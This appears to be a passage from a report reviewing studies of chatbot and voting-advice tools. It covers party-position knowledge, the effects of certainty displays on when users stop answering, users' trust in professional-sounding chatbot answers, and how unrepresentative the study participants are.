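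Chatbots that focus on the parties may teach voters more. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments in which young adults used a language model that drew on official party documents. Their knowledge of party positions improved, while the effects on their party preferences were weaker. A University of Toronto article on what appear to be the same experiments (Macdonald, 2026) reports nearly 2,900 participants, all under 35 and without a party affiliation. These results may differ from those of the Tilburg chatbot partly because its buttons explained the statements, while voters had to type a question to learn a party's position.

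Explanations may also matter less than how people use them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a Llama 3.1 chatbot, states in its subtitle that "engagement and efficacy matter more than explanations". In political research, efficacy usually means people's confidence that they can understand and take part in politics.

All these studies are about understanding politics. A 2026 experiment by Bachmann and colleagues is more relevant to understanding a recommendation, although it didn't involve a language model. It tested ways of telling voters how much their recommendations might still change if they answered more questions.

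The researchers recruited 130 people in the canton of Zurich and excluded 27 from the analysis, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions or taking an implausible amount of time. Participants could stop after 20 questions or continue to 75. One group saw no information about certainty, and the others saw one of four displays:

| Display | Average number of questions answered | How well users felt they understood it | How accurate they thought it was |
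|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | – | – |
| A bar showing the estimated certainty | 63 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The same bar with inflated figures | 49 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Names of likely candidates | 68 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Names of likely candidates, with percentages | 65 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Participants felt that they understood the plain list of names much better than the list with percentages, even though the plain list was more likely to include candidates who would later drop out. The paper concludes that users prefer simple displays to accurate ones. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because people were about equally interested in using the site whichever display they saw. The researchers acknowledge that they asked only whether participants felt they understood the display. One participant mistook the bar for a rating of their answers.

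The most worrying result came from the group shown an inflated bar. When they stopped, the bar showed 77% on average, while the software's real estimate was 58%. They answered fewer questions than participants shown a bar with the real estimate, yet they didn't rate their bar as less accurate. Most participants said the display hadn't influenced when they stopped. Users' approval is therefore a poor test of whether a display is accurate.

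Zhu and colleagues' interviews suggest that the same is true of chatbots. People trusted the answers partly because of their professional tone, which one interviewee called "scientific". Another accepted the chatbot's recommendations until the interviewer mentioned that they might be wrong, and only then remembered that the chatbot had never disagreed with them. Sources would help such users only if the users or someone else opened them.

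### Who took part in the studies

The participants in these studies are a poor guide to how the whole electorate would react. Zhu and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online, with a median age of 30. Nearly half of the volunteers used a chatbot every week, and 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat. The CDU/CSU was favoured by 6.9% of them but won 30% of the vote, while the Greens were favoured by 23.6% and won 11.9%.

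This imbalance probably made the chatbot look more neutral than it would to voters in general, because participants further to the right were more likely to think it favoured certain parties. The odds rose by 32% for each point further right on an 11-point scale, so they would be about three times as high for someone at 7 as for someone at 3.

The Zurich participants were older and slightly more conservative than the canton's population. About half had never used a VAA, which makes them more useful for studying new users, but they were paid to take part and might not have opened a VAA otherwise. The Toronto researchers likewise invited young people without a party to use their chatbot. Such experiments can show that a chatbot helps people who try it, but not how many less interested voters would try it without an invitation. Even in Kamoen and colleagues' first experiment, where the chatbot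 was already open on the screen, participants used it in only about 45% of cases.

A larger experiment may answer some of these questions. Bachmann's *Adaptive Dialogue Management for Conversational Voting Advice Applications* describes a study of 200 people in Switzerland. It compares adaptive questionnaires with fixed ones, and also compares a chatbot that interviews voters with one that waits for their questions. Another group discusses a political topic with GPT-5. The conference abstract reports no results. The planned measures include user experience, political knowledge and voting intention, but not whether participants can correctly say why a party came first or which answer would have changed the result.
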